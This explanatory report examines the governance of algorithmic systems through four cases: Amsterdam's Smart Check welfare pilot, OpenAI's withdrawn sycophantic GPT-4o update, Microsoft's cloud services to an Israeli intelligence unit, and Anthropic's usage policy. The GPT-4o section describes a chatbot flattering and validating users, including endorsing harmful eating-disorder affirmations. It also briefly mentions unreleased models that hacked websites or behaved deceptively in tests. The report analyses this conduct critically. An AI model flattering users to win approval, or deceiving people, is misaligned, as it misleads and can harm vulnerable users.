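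Critics argued that the city had tested the wrong thing. De Zwart acknowledged that the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend, but called the project "fundamentally a bad idea". He questioned whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had distrusted the plan from the start. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that officials would hide behind the technology and that mistakes would become harder to correct.

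The critics are right that no pilot could have answered these objections. Even if the model had been accurate and unbiased, as the city required, the Participation Council would still have thought it disproportionate to profile every applicant. The elected council could have decided whether such profiling was acceptable in March 2022, before most of the testing, and it probably should have debated the question then, taking the Participation Council's letter into account. It might have approved the project anyway, but the city would have known whether its representatives accepted the purpose before its staff spent another year and a half on the method.

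Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, also raises a good objection to stopping, which is that the city returned to caseworkers whose selections were biased too, according to the city's own analysis. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The condition that ended the project does seem to set a higher standard for AI. No test on 1,600 applications could rule out discrimination with certainty, and the caseworkers would have failed the same condition. A fairer rule would have compared the model with the caseworkers, provided the city had also decided it was willing to profile applicants at all.

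A model applies the same mistake to everyone, while caseworkers differ, and this disadvantage might justify some extra caution. But it doesn't justify ignoring the caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

### What the city has done since

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city did not give up algorithms in general. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the city executive's reply to the regional audit office about seven weeks before Smart Check ended, called a ban undesirable and unnecessary. The executive promised that officials would submit high-risk algorithms to it for approval, and accepted the audit office's advice to discuss with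 the elected council how certain the city should be that an algorithm is free of bias. If the executive and the council had agreed on an answer before the pilot, the team would have known what result it needed.

The elected council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the system wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision doesn't mention Smart Check. A year later the city created a successor with 6 to 12 members, under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The new council normally has six weeks to respond to a request for advice and can extend this once, by up to four weeks. The executive must expressly weigh advice that arrives on time but may ignore late advice.

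The new council can't veto a project, so the city could go ahead with another Smart Check over its objections. Former members of the Participation Council can't join, because the city wants to give other people a turn. That is a normal reason for a term limit, but the rule also excludes everyone who had learned to question a model like this one. In its *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city tells staff to make clear from the start what they will do with residents' input, and to explain their decisions afterwards, including those that go against that input.

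De Zwart suggested using the technology to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Amsterdam has done something close to this since July 2022 with *DIAfragma*, a simple set of rules that covers about 124,000 people and finds those who may qualify for other low-income schemes. If the city isn't sure that someone qualifies, it sends them a partly completed application form to check and sign. Since July 2025, the city has also used a *Discharge advice tool* to pick out requests for municipal tax relief that meet the conditions, and an employee makes the final decision. A mistake with either tool is more likely to make someone miss a payment than to get them investigated. A missed payment can still hurt a poor household, but the person can usually apply in the ordinary way.

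An agency that collects data to help people can later use it for fraud control. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) describes an algorithm that the national benefits agency uses to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so it can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted this help by June 2024. In May 2025, the Netherlands Court of Audit warned that the agency could use what parents shared with their advisers for supervision or fraud detection. Colleagues who looked for abuse could open the advisers' notes. The agency was still using the algorithm in December 2026.

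## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter people and agree with them too readily. The company began to withdraw it four days later. OpenAI had a written rule against this in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. But it had no pre-launch test for it, so nobody had to show that the update complied.

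Researchers call the behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes it as a pattern in which a model tailors its answers to win people's approval without making them any better. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them. Asking a chatbot for encouragement is an ordinary, intended use, but OpenAI hadn't meant ChatGPT to give answers like that one.

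The fullest evidence is in two OpenAI documents, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). The first attributes the sycophancy to the training, but only the second reveals that some of OpenAI's testers had doubts before the release.

### What changed in training

OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, staff test many small training changes separately, then combine them in a single model.

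One stage of this training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves.

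The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that the chatbot's memory of a user can worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

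An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. A user asks whether to quit a steady job to sell candles. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal from users' ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9. At first, the primary signal counts for 80% of the total score. Two training changes then each reduce its share by 15 percentage points.

| Share of the primary signal | Score of the candid answer | Score of the flattering answer |
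|---|---|---|
| 80% (before the changes) | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 65% (one change) | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 50% (both changes) | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Training starts to favour flattery only when both changes are made. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, so testing them separately would reveal no problem. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights, but they describe this kind of interaction.

### Approval and benefit

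The ratings were worth collecting because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people rate an answer when they read it, often long before they know whether it was good advice. The would-be candle seller might be delighted with the praise today and rate it highly, then regret it in a year.

OpenAI's stated goal was for ChatGPT to help users explore ideas and make decisions, and an unwelcome answer is sometimes the most helpful one. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

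That should help with the candle seller, who will eventually be dissatisfied. It would do less for someone who has become attached to the chatbot and may be satisfied for months while seeing less of their friends. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit against OpenAI, cites a four-week MIT Media Lab study in which people who spent more time each day with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally. The study doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the loneliness, since lonely people may use chatbots more, but it is a good reason not to treat frequent use as a sign of benefit.

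OpenAI also planned to let users choose among several default personalities. This would accommodate different tastes, but the people most at risk from flattery may well be the ones who choose a flattering personality.

### What the reviewers noticed

The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which used fixed sets of questions to assess areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

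The safety tests could block a release, but they focused mostly on malicious users and also covered questions on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. They could miss a conversation with a user who wants praise for a bad business plan, since that user isn't malicious and may never mention either subject.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the existing version. Users who received the update seemed to like it. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), which Khaleej Times reprinted, four employees said that users of this version, known internally as HH, were also more likely to come back daily.

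OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on such ratings. The model was therefore likely to do well in the tests whether or not its answers had become more useful, so a good result gave OpenAI little independent evidence that they had.

The trial was also poorly suited to finding rare but serious harm. Suppose 100,000 people took part and flattery could seriously hurt 100 of them. Even if all 100 had switched from approval to disapproval, the approval rate would have fallen by only 0.1 percentage points, and some of them would probably have liked the flattery. The same proportion of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time would be 500,000 people.

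Only OpenAI's "vibe check" picked up the problem. In this check, experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it behaves as the Model Spec intends. OpenAI says that some testers thought the model felt slightly off and some worried about its tone and style, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged". The New York Times, however, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

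The difference matters because a colleague who finds something slightly off is much easier to overrule than one who has named the problem. The newspaper relied on unnamed employees, and OpenAI had an interest in making the warning sound vague. Even by OpenAI's account, though, the testers had noticed something that did not show up in any of the measurements.

### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI says the update had good test results, and it had to decide whether to hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because trial users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable*, which summarises a newspaper investigation, is harsher and says that management prioritised engagement.

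The decision had some justification, since testers will often dislike something about a new version, and a company that stopped for every such comment would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days and written a test. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. They could have given the old and new versions a few hundred bad plans and false beliefs and counted how often each version endorsed them. A short delay would have done little harm compared with the risk of giving a faulty update to hundreds of millions of people.

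The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update in advance, and it included too little detail in the release notes about what was new. Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

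OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because it runs the model on its own servers and still had the old version. Amsterdam caught its problem in a limited pilot, whereas OpenAI's small trial had looked like a success and the problem became clear only after the full release. It also helped that the change was sudden and that many users found it ridiculous. People might not have complained if OpenAI had spread the same shift over a year.

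Something like that may already have been happening before the update. The New York Times reports that in March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with a chatbot that understood them as no person ever had. The Decoder adds that OpenAI went back to the March version, which also had problems with sycophancy. If so, the withdrawal removed the worst of the behaviour but restored a model that already needed a review.

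### The promised changes to launch review

In its second account, OpenAI announced six changes. Some are much easier to check from outside than others.

| What OpenAI promised | What would show that it happened |
|---|---|
| Treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good | A launch that OpenAI delayed or cancelled for this reason |
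| In some cases, add a test phase for volunteers before launch | Invitations to users |
| Give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing | Internal records of launch decisions |
| Improve offline tests and A/B tests | Published methods and results, including for sycophancy |
| Measure better how well models follow the Model Spec | Published results for each principle |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Release notes |

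The promise to block launches is the most important because it directly addresses the mistake of April 2025. OpenAI committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measures or testers' impressions, so a bad feeling among experts could now be enough. It didn't say who would decide, how many testers would have to object, or whether someone whose bonus or reputation depends on growth could overrule them. The public also wouldn't normally find out about a blocked launch.

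In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company also mentions reminders to take a break. These measures may well help people who already use the chatbot, but they don't show that a worried tester can stop the next update.

OpenAI retired several GPT-4o variants in February 2026 and cited sycophancy as the reason, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. Companies also retire old models because newer ones are better or cheaper to run, so the retirement is weak evidence that the review process changed.

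OpenAI also said it hadn't fully recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. No one at the company had to request or approve this change of use. A review triggered only by new versions of the model wouldn't catch it, because users had changed what they did with the existing one. Regularly reading anonymised conversations, as the British Assist team did with its early users, would be more likely to catch it. Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy instead sets requirements in advance for chatbots that people may become attached to.

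### From side effect to lawsuit

The episode later became part of several legal disputes about ChatGPT. A group of state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, with concerns about sycophantic answers. On 12 June 2026, OpenAI received a subpoena from a coalition of states. Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026) reports that the subpoena covers user engagement and retention, the treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe* puts the number of attorneys general at 42 and lists model sycophancy among the subjects. The subpoena could therefore produce internal records showing whether OpenAI kept its promises about launches.

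Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI designed sycophancy as a feature to draw people into longer conversations, whereas OpenAI describes it as a side effect. The known facts don't fully support either description. OpenAI's accounts plausibly explain how the flattery arose without anyone asking for it. But the company chose to reward approval, and it released the update after its own testers had raised doubts, so the effect was at least partly foreseeable by then.

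The complaint also shows how hard it is to connect a particular harm with a particular version. It names several people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect", then quotes OpenAI's admission that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". One of them was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to the complaint, he died on the day of a public talk by Altman, and the recording it cites is dated 15 April 2025. The update came out nine days after that date, so it can't explain his death. This doesn't rule out a role for earlier versions of GPT-4o, given the signs of trouble in March.

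Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced over several weeks that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. According to the Florida Attorney General, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined Brooks's conversations and found that ChatGPT agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. These figures cover only one man's conversations with GPT-4o. OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.5 by April 2026, and finding out how agreeable its later models are would require new tests.

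Eight more states filed separate lawsuits on 14 October 2026. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia while pretending to be agreeable and compassionate, according to the Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Dozens of private lawsuits are also pending. These are all allegations, and a court may find that the company did enough.

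### Safety promises as legal evidence

These cases didn't require a law that mentions sycophancy, because consumer protection law forbids unfair and deceptive business practices in general. Broadly, a practice is deceptive if a company's claims are likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them. Florida argues that ChatGPT is also unfair because it causes substantial harm that outweighs its benefits and that the public can't reasonably avoid. A safety promise is relevant to both arguments because customers may rely on it when deciding whether to use a product or let their children use it.

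The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces such rules nationally, has compared AI companies' words with their conduct for several years. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms* explains that in 2023 the FTC asked OpenAI for all its advertisements and public statements about its products' capabilities and accuracy, and for any research on what consumers understood about those products. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect people, how the companies reduce harm to children, what they tell users and parents about risks, and how they enforce their own rules.

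The 2026 inquiry is wider and isn't mainly about agreeable chatbots. It began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that it followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

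With both sets of documents, investigators can check a public promise against what happened inside the company. Suppose OpenAI's testers object to a future model's personality, and the company releases it anyway because users like it. In 2024 that would have been a questionable business decision. Now it might also contradict the commitment to block such launches that OpenAI published in May 2025, and a regulator could argue that the commitment misled people. A general statement that safety is "core to our mission", which Florida also quotes, is harder to prove false because it doesn't commit the company to any specific action.

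The FTC uses these demands to collect evidence before a possible lawsuit, and they don't mean that either company broke the law. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, and that it said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

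This kind of enforcement encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to make vaguer ones and admit less. OpenAI's accounts are valuable because they explain a bad decision in some detail, but Florida quoted the first one in court 13 months after it appeared. A cautious lawyer would advise the next company to publish only a short account. The power to demand internal documents partly makes up for this, since a company that says little in public must still hand over what its testers wrote.

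## Microsoft and the Israeli military's use of its cloud

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud and AI services that it sold to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defence. Journalists had reported that the military's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In May, Microsoft had reviewed the ministry's use of its products and found no breach of its rules. In a second review, investigators judged the use from Microsoft's own business records. They did not open the stored files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy.

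### The first review

Israel's defence ministry buys software, professional services, cloud storage and AI services such as translation from Microsoft on standard commercial terms. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the military used much more of them. The Associated Press examined internal company information and reported that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the attack, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The military's use of Microsoft's servers rose by almost two thirds in the first two months of the war.

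After press reports and complaints from employees, Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. On 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service or AI code of conduct. It acknowledged that it can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does in a government cloud run by other companies.

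Microsoft didn't publish the outside firm's report or name the firm. It also didn't answer when asked whether the reviewers had spoken to the Israeli military, according to *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025). No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, demanded the full report. Months later, Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), a document for shareholders, identified the firm as Covington & Burling.

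### From the newspaper report to the cut-off

The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation on 6 August 2025. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Unit 8200's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, while Azure allowed it to store the calls of millions of people. Microsoft engineers worked with the unit to build a separate area of Azure for it. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza, and several said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

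Microsoft told the journalists that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians. The army said that Microsoft was not working, and had never worked, with it on storing or processing data. The army denied the use, whereas the US Department of War openly rejected Anthropic's limits.

The public evidence doesn't show whether Microsoft's account or the journalists' is right. If Microsoft is right, the customer put an approved service to a new use, as the managers did in the invented call centre. If the journalists are right, storing intelligence in bulk was the purpose from the start, and someone at Microsoft should have assessed it before the engineers began work.

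Microsoft hired Covington again on 15 August, this time with technical help from a consulting firm. On 25 September, 50 days after The Guardian's article, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, shared the review's findings so far with employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the article, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled "specified" subscriptions.

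Microsoft has described this finding in different ways. It told shareholders that some of the ministry's use had "violated our terms of service". In June 2026, its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* went back to Smith's more cautious wording and added that Covington's factual findings hadn't changed. A shareholder proposal published by the faith-based group IPJC (2026) treats the summary as confirmation that the cloud held mass surveillance data. This overstates the evidence, since nobody working for Microsoft had looked at the data.

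### What business records can show

Microsoft based the investigation on the principles that it doesn't provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and that it respects its customers' privacy. The investigators could read financial statements, internal documents, emails and staff messages, but not the ministry's files, because of the privacy principle.

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
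|---|---|---|
| Storage use | How much data the customer keeps, and how fast the amount grows | Whether the files are phone calls, drone videos or backups |
| Data centre location | Which country the data is in | Whose data it is |
| AI services bought | Whether the customer pays for translation or transcription, and how much | Whose words the software translates, and what happens to the text |
| Emails and project documents | What the customer told Microsoft it wanted | What the customer did afterwards |

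The leaked documents suggest that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands by July 2025. The journalists converted this to about 200 million hours of audio, which implies a rate of 128 kilobits per second. The same amount of data could hold 400 million hours of audio at 64 kilobits per second, a common rate for telephone calls, or about 13 million hours of video at 2 megabits per second. Dozens of army units also buy cloud services from Microsoft, and the journalists couldn't tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

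A large and growing data store, a bill for translation and an email about audio files reveal more together than any one of them does alone, and would make most people suspicious. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the unit had run out of space for audio files, and that "you don't have to be a genius" to work out the rest.

Even then, the records might not show whether the unit was recording everyone or only suspects, which determines whether the use counts as mass surveillance. Microsoft doesn't define the term in any of its three public statements on the case. It treats its rule against mass surveillance as a fixed prohibition, so any lives the project may have saved don't count in the project's favour. But the prohibition is hard to enforce if nobody is allowed to examine the facts that would show a breach.

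Microsoft partly worked around this by giving the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. This was sensible, since the ministry could open its own files without breaching anyone's contract. But Microsoft doesn't say whether the ministry replied.

### Two claims to privacy

Microsoft has good reasons not to read customers' files. Hospitals, newspapers and other governments also store data on Azure, and they would have less reason to trust Microsoft if an accusation in the press were enough for it to open a customer's files. In this case, investigators would also have had to listen to private calls, further intruding on the people recorded.

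However, the rule protected a military agency's secrecy, while the people whose calls were at issue had no contract with Microsoft under which they could complain. Smith traces both principles to privacy as a fundamental right, but he doesn't explain why the customer's privacy should come first when the two conflict. He does mention the "business value" of customers' trust.

*Risky Business*, a briefing for investors also titled *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, argues that Microsoft chose this limit when it let its terms of service define what it could investigate. That is right at least for future contracts, because Microsoft could require military customers to certify what kinds of data they store, or to let an independent inspector with a security clearance check a sample. An intelligence agency might well refuse, and Microsoft would then have to decide, before any data arrived,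 whether to sell to it without any check.

### Why the first review missed it

If the unit had been storing calls in the Netherlands for years, Microsoft had records of that storage during the first review. The blind spots that Microsoft admitted in May 2025 don't explain that review's failure, because the recordings were allegedly on Microsoft's own servers, not the ministry's. Nor does a change of law firm, because Covington worked on both reviews.

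The question the reviewers asked is probably part of the explanation. In May, Microsoft described its rules as a ban on harming people and looked mainly for evidence that its products had helped to target or hurt someone, which a storage bill would not show. By August, the reviewers had a named unit, a product, a type of file and a rule that would forbid the use. Microsoft said the new allegations were more precise.

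The first reviewers also depended on what employees told them. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) cites the Israeli newspaper Globes, which reported that Microsoft had examined whether its Israeli subsidiary was open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left after that investigation, and several managers from its governance division reportedly left too. According to The Guardian, investigators also asked whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties between the company and the military. Microsoft mentions none of this in its final summary. The reports don't show that anyone misled the first reviewers, but they make interviews look like a weak source of evidence.

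The investors argue that the first reviewers could have found some of The Guardian's evidence, since it came from internal Microsoft documents, but didn't examine it. Smith stresses instead that the newspaper had sources outside Microsoft with information the company couldn't access. Both may be right, since documents could reveal the size of the project while intelligence officers explained what was in the files. Without the first report or a list of what the reviewers read, outsiders can't tell how much they overlooked.

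### Protesters, leakers and staff who knew

Some employees contributed by protesting in public. The National reports that an engineer interrupted a speech by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in May 2025, and that protesters occupied Smith's office in August. In *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, calls the cut-off a major achievement for these employees. They kept up the pressure on Microsoft, but most probably had no direct knowledge of what was on the servers.

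Other employees were much closer to the customer. In one leaked document, someone at Microsoft described daily contact with Unit 8200. An intelligence source said some of the engineers on the project had served in the unit. At least a few people from Microsoft talked to the journalists. If someone with the same knowledge had reported it internally in 2022, Microsoft might have reviewed the project three years earlier.

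In November 2025, Microsoft added a channel called Trusted Technology Review to the system employees use to report misconduct. In a message published by GeekWire, Smith said reports could be anonymous and promised that nobody would suffer for making one.

The channel is useful only if people close to the customer use it. An engineer who once served in the unit may see nothing wrong with the project, or may believe that secrecy law forbids reporting it. If only ten people know about a project, colleagues may be able to guess who made an anonymous report. Some employees may also remember that Microsoft fired Hossam Nasr in October 2024 after he helped to organise an unauthorised vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Reporting is different from protesting, but a nervous employee may still fear being punished for it.

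### The five follow-up steps

In its June 2026 summary, Microsoft announced work in five areas:

1. Microsoft is strengthening the checks it makes before it signs contracts related to national security. A new contract triggers this check, and a renewal should too.
2. It will review how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. This isn't a review trigger, but it may affect whether other triggers work. If an employee with a clearance can't tell headquarters what a customer is doing, headquarters may never learn that there is something to review.
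3. It will periodically review its acceptable-use and national security policies, and how it applies them, when the scope of work changes or events intervene. This is the clearest review trigger of the five.
4. It will give employees more guidance on what the policies mean in practice and when to escalate a question. This doesn't start a review by itself, but it makes reports more likely.
5. It will provide more ways for employees to raise concerns, including Trusted Technology Review. A report can trigger a review at any time, without waiting for a contract or a scheduled date.

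Microsoft doesn't say how often the periodic reviews will take place or which events count, though the outbreak of a war would be an obvious one. It says it is re-examining the triggers for extra checks, but not what the new ones will be. Globes reports that the ministry wants to renew its contract at the end of 2026, so the first step may soon be tested.

None of the five steps expressly uses the data Microsoft already collects on how much of each service a customer buys. A company could, for instance, require a review whenever a military customer's storage doubles within six months or when it first buys transcription in bulk. The growth in AI use that the Associated Press found would have exceeded almost any such threshold, and Microsoft could have detected it without opening the customer's files.

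Some alarms would be false, since an army at war also needs more computing for supplies, payroll and field hospitals. But after an alarm, someone would only have to ask the customer what had changed. Microsoft promised in its proxy statement to keep refining how it monitors high-risk uses, and this would be an easy way to start.

Microsoft also promised in that document to publish Covington's recommendations. The final summary combines them with the company's own ideas, so readers can't tell what Covington suggested or whether Microsoft left anything out.

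### Criticism of the decision

Human rights groups welcomed the cut-off but thought it too narrow. Human Rights Watch called it "an important first step" in *Israel/Palestine* (2025) and, with five partner organisations, urged Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with the Israeli military and government and to suspend any service that contributes to abuses. AFSC knew of no earlier case of a technology company ending services to the Israeli military mid-contract over human rights, but objected that Microsoft was still providing other services. A year after an employee protest, its organisers were still calling for Microsoft to cut its ties with the military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

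Microsoft can reasonably treat word processing differently from an archive of intercepted calls. The investigation's close focus on The Guardian's allegations is harder to defend. Microsoft disabled what the newspaper had helped it find, and it hasn't said whether anyone checked the other army units that use Azure. The second review also seems not to have addressed air strikes. Microsoft's final summary neither repeats nor withdraws its earlier statement that it had found no evidence of harm.

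The complaint that Microsoft acted late is stronger. Human Rights Watch argues that years of reports about Israel's treatment of Palestinians gave the company ample reason to check more closely. The investors' briefing adds that in 2023 the law firm Foley Hoag, which had studied Microsoft's work for US police and immigration agencies, advised the company to "consider" assessing its business with military agencies. The briefing found no public confirmation that Microsoft had done so. It also notes that cloud storage looks less dangerous than a product such as face recognition, which Microsoft does limit. Microsoft's pre-release reviews also would not reveal what a customer later stores.

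Microsoft's board replied that the company already checks human rights risks continuously and that outside assessors examine its practices. It considered investors' proposal for a report on the effectiveness of these checks redundant. Shareholders rejected the proposal in December 2025, but 26.34% of the votes were in favour, according to Microsoft's published results. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) says that investors have filed it again for a vote on 8 December 2026, and that the filers hold more than $300 million in shares, up from $80 million.

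The requested report would address the main question, whether Microsoft's checks work, and the board's reply doesn't answer it. A company can check continuously and still miss something important, and Microsoft acted on this case only after journalists had described it.

### When the customer can go elsewhere

The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 quickly moved its data out of the Netherlands after the August article. JNS said the data reportedly went to Amazon Web Services. Microsoft says only that the ministry "apparently planned" a transfer to a competitor. If the move was as quick as reported, Microsoft may have disabled storage that was already partly or wholly empty. Copying 11,500 terabytes takes about 11 days at 100 gigabits per second.

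If the unit did move everything, Palestinians are probably under no less surveillance than before. The refusal still ended Microsoft's part in that surveillance, which satisfies the company's principle, because that principle covers only what Microsoft provides. The refusal also caused the unit some trouble and delay, and showed other customers that the rule applies even to a government at war.

The move may also have made the data harder for courts to reach. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that foreign lawsuits could force cloud companies to hand over data or restrict services, citing French and German laws on human rights in supply chains. Amazon and Google agreed to build data centres in Israel under a government contract called Nimbus, partly to keep such data away from foreign regulators. Microsoft also bid for that contract, and GeekWire cites a Guardian report that the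 bid failed because Microsoft wouldn't accept all of Israel's demands. Nobody has confirmed where the recordings are now, but if they are in Israel, a European court would have much less power over them.

These effects don't oblige Microsoft to keep a customer that breaks its rules, since any company could use the same argument to justify almost any sale. They do suggest that the best time to refuse is before the customer has built a system and filled it with data, when a refusal is most likely to change its plans. A refusal would also be more effective if the other large providers enforced the same rule. Lawfare argues that governments' reliance on technology companies gives those companies a new practical ability to regulate surveillance, but one company has little of that power when two others offer the same service.

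Microsoft's influence over this customer is already shrinking. According to the Globes report cited by The Decoder, Israeli defence units have moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, and the ministry may keep Microsoft mainly for simpler products such as desktop software. Microsoft would then have fewer records in which to detect another breach and fewer services to withdraw in response.

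## Anthropic's usage policy and the US Department of War

A developer with many customers can't assess each one's plans separately, so it has to judge kinds of use in advance, and it publishes the results as an acceptable-use policy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one of the most detailed. In 2026 it lost a large customer, the US Department of War (as the Department of Defense now calls itself), over two of its limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. While Microsoft had to work out from business records what the Israeli military was doing with its cloud, the department openly demanded the right to use Claude for anything lawful.

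### The structure of the policy

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has three parts. Universal standards list what nobody may do with Claude, high-risk requirements set conditions for uses that could seriously affect someone, and additional guidelines cover particular products. For example, a company whose chatbot talks to the public must disclose that the chatbot is an AI.

The universal standards are fixed prohibitions. Among other things, users may not design weapons, write targeting software, track people without their consent, or have Claude suggest whom the police should arrest. They also may not build systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This rule goes further than the EU's ban. If the invented call centre had used Claude to judge how tense its agents sounded, it would probably have broken the policy in any country.

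The high-risk requirements cover eleven areas, including credit, housing, employment and public benefits. Before anyone acts on Claude's recommendation in these areas, a qualified person with the authority to change it must review it. The user must also tell the person affected that AI played a part. Employment includes dismissals, so the call-centre managers would also have broken this rule if they had sacked the bottom 30 agents without this review.

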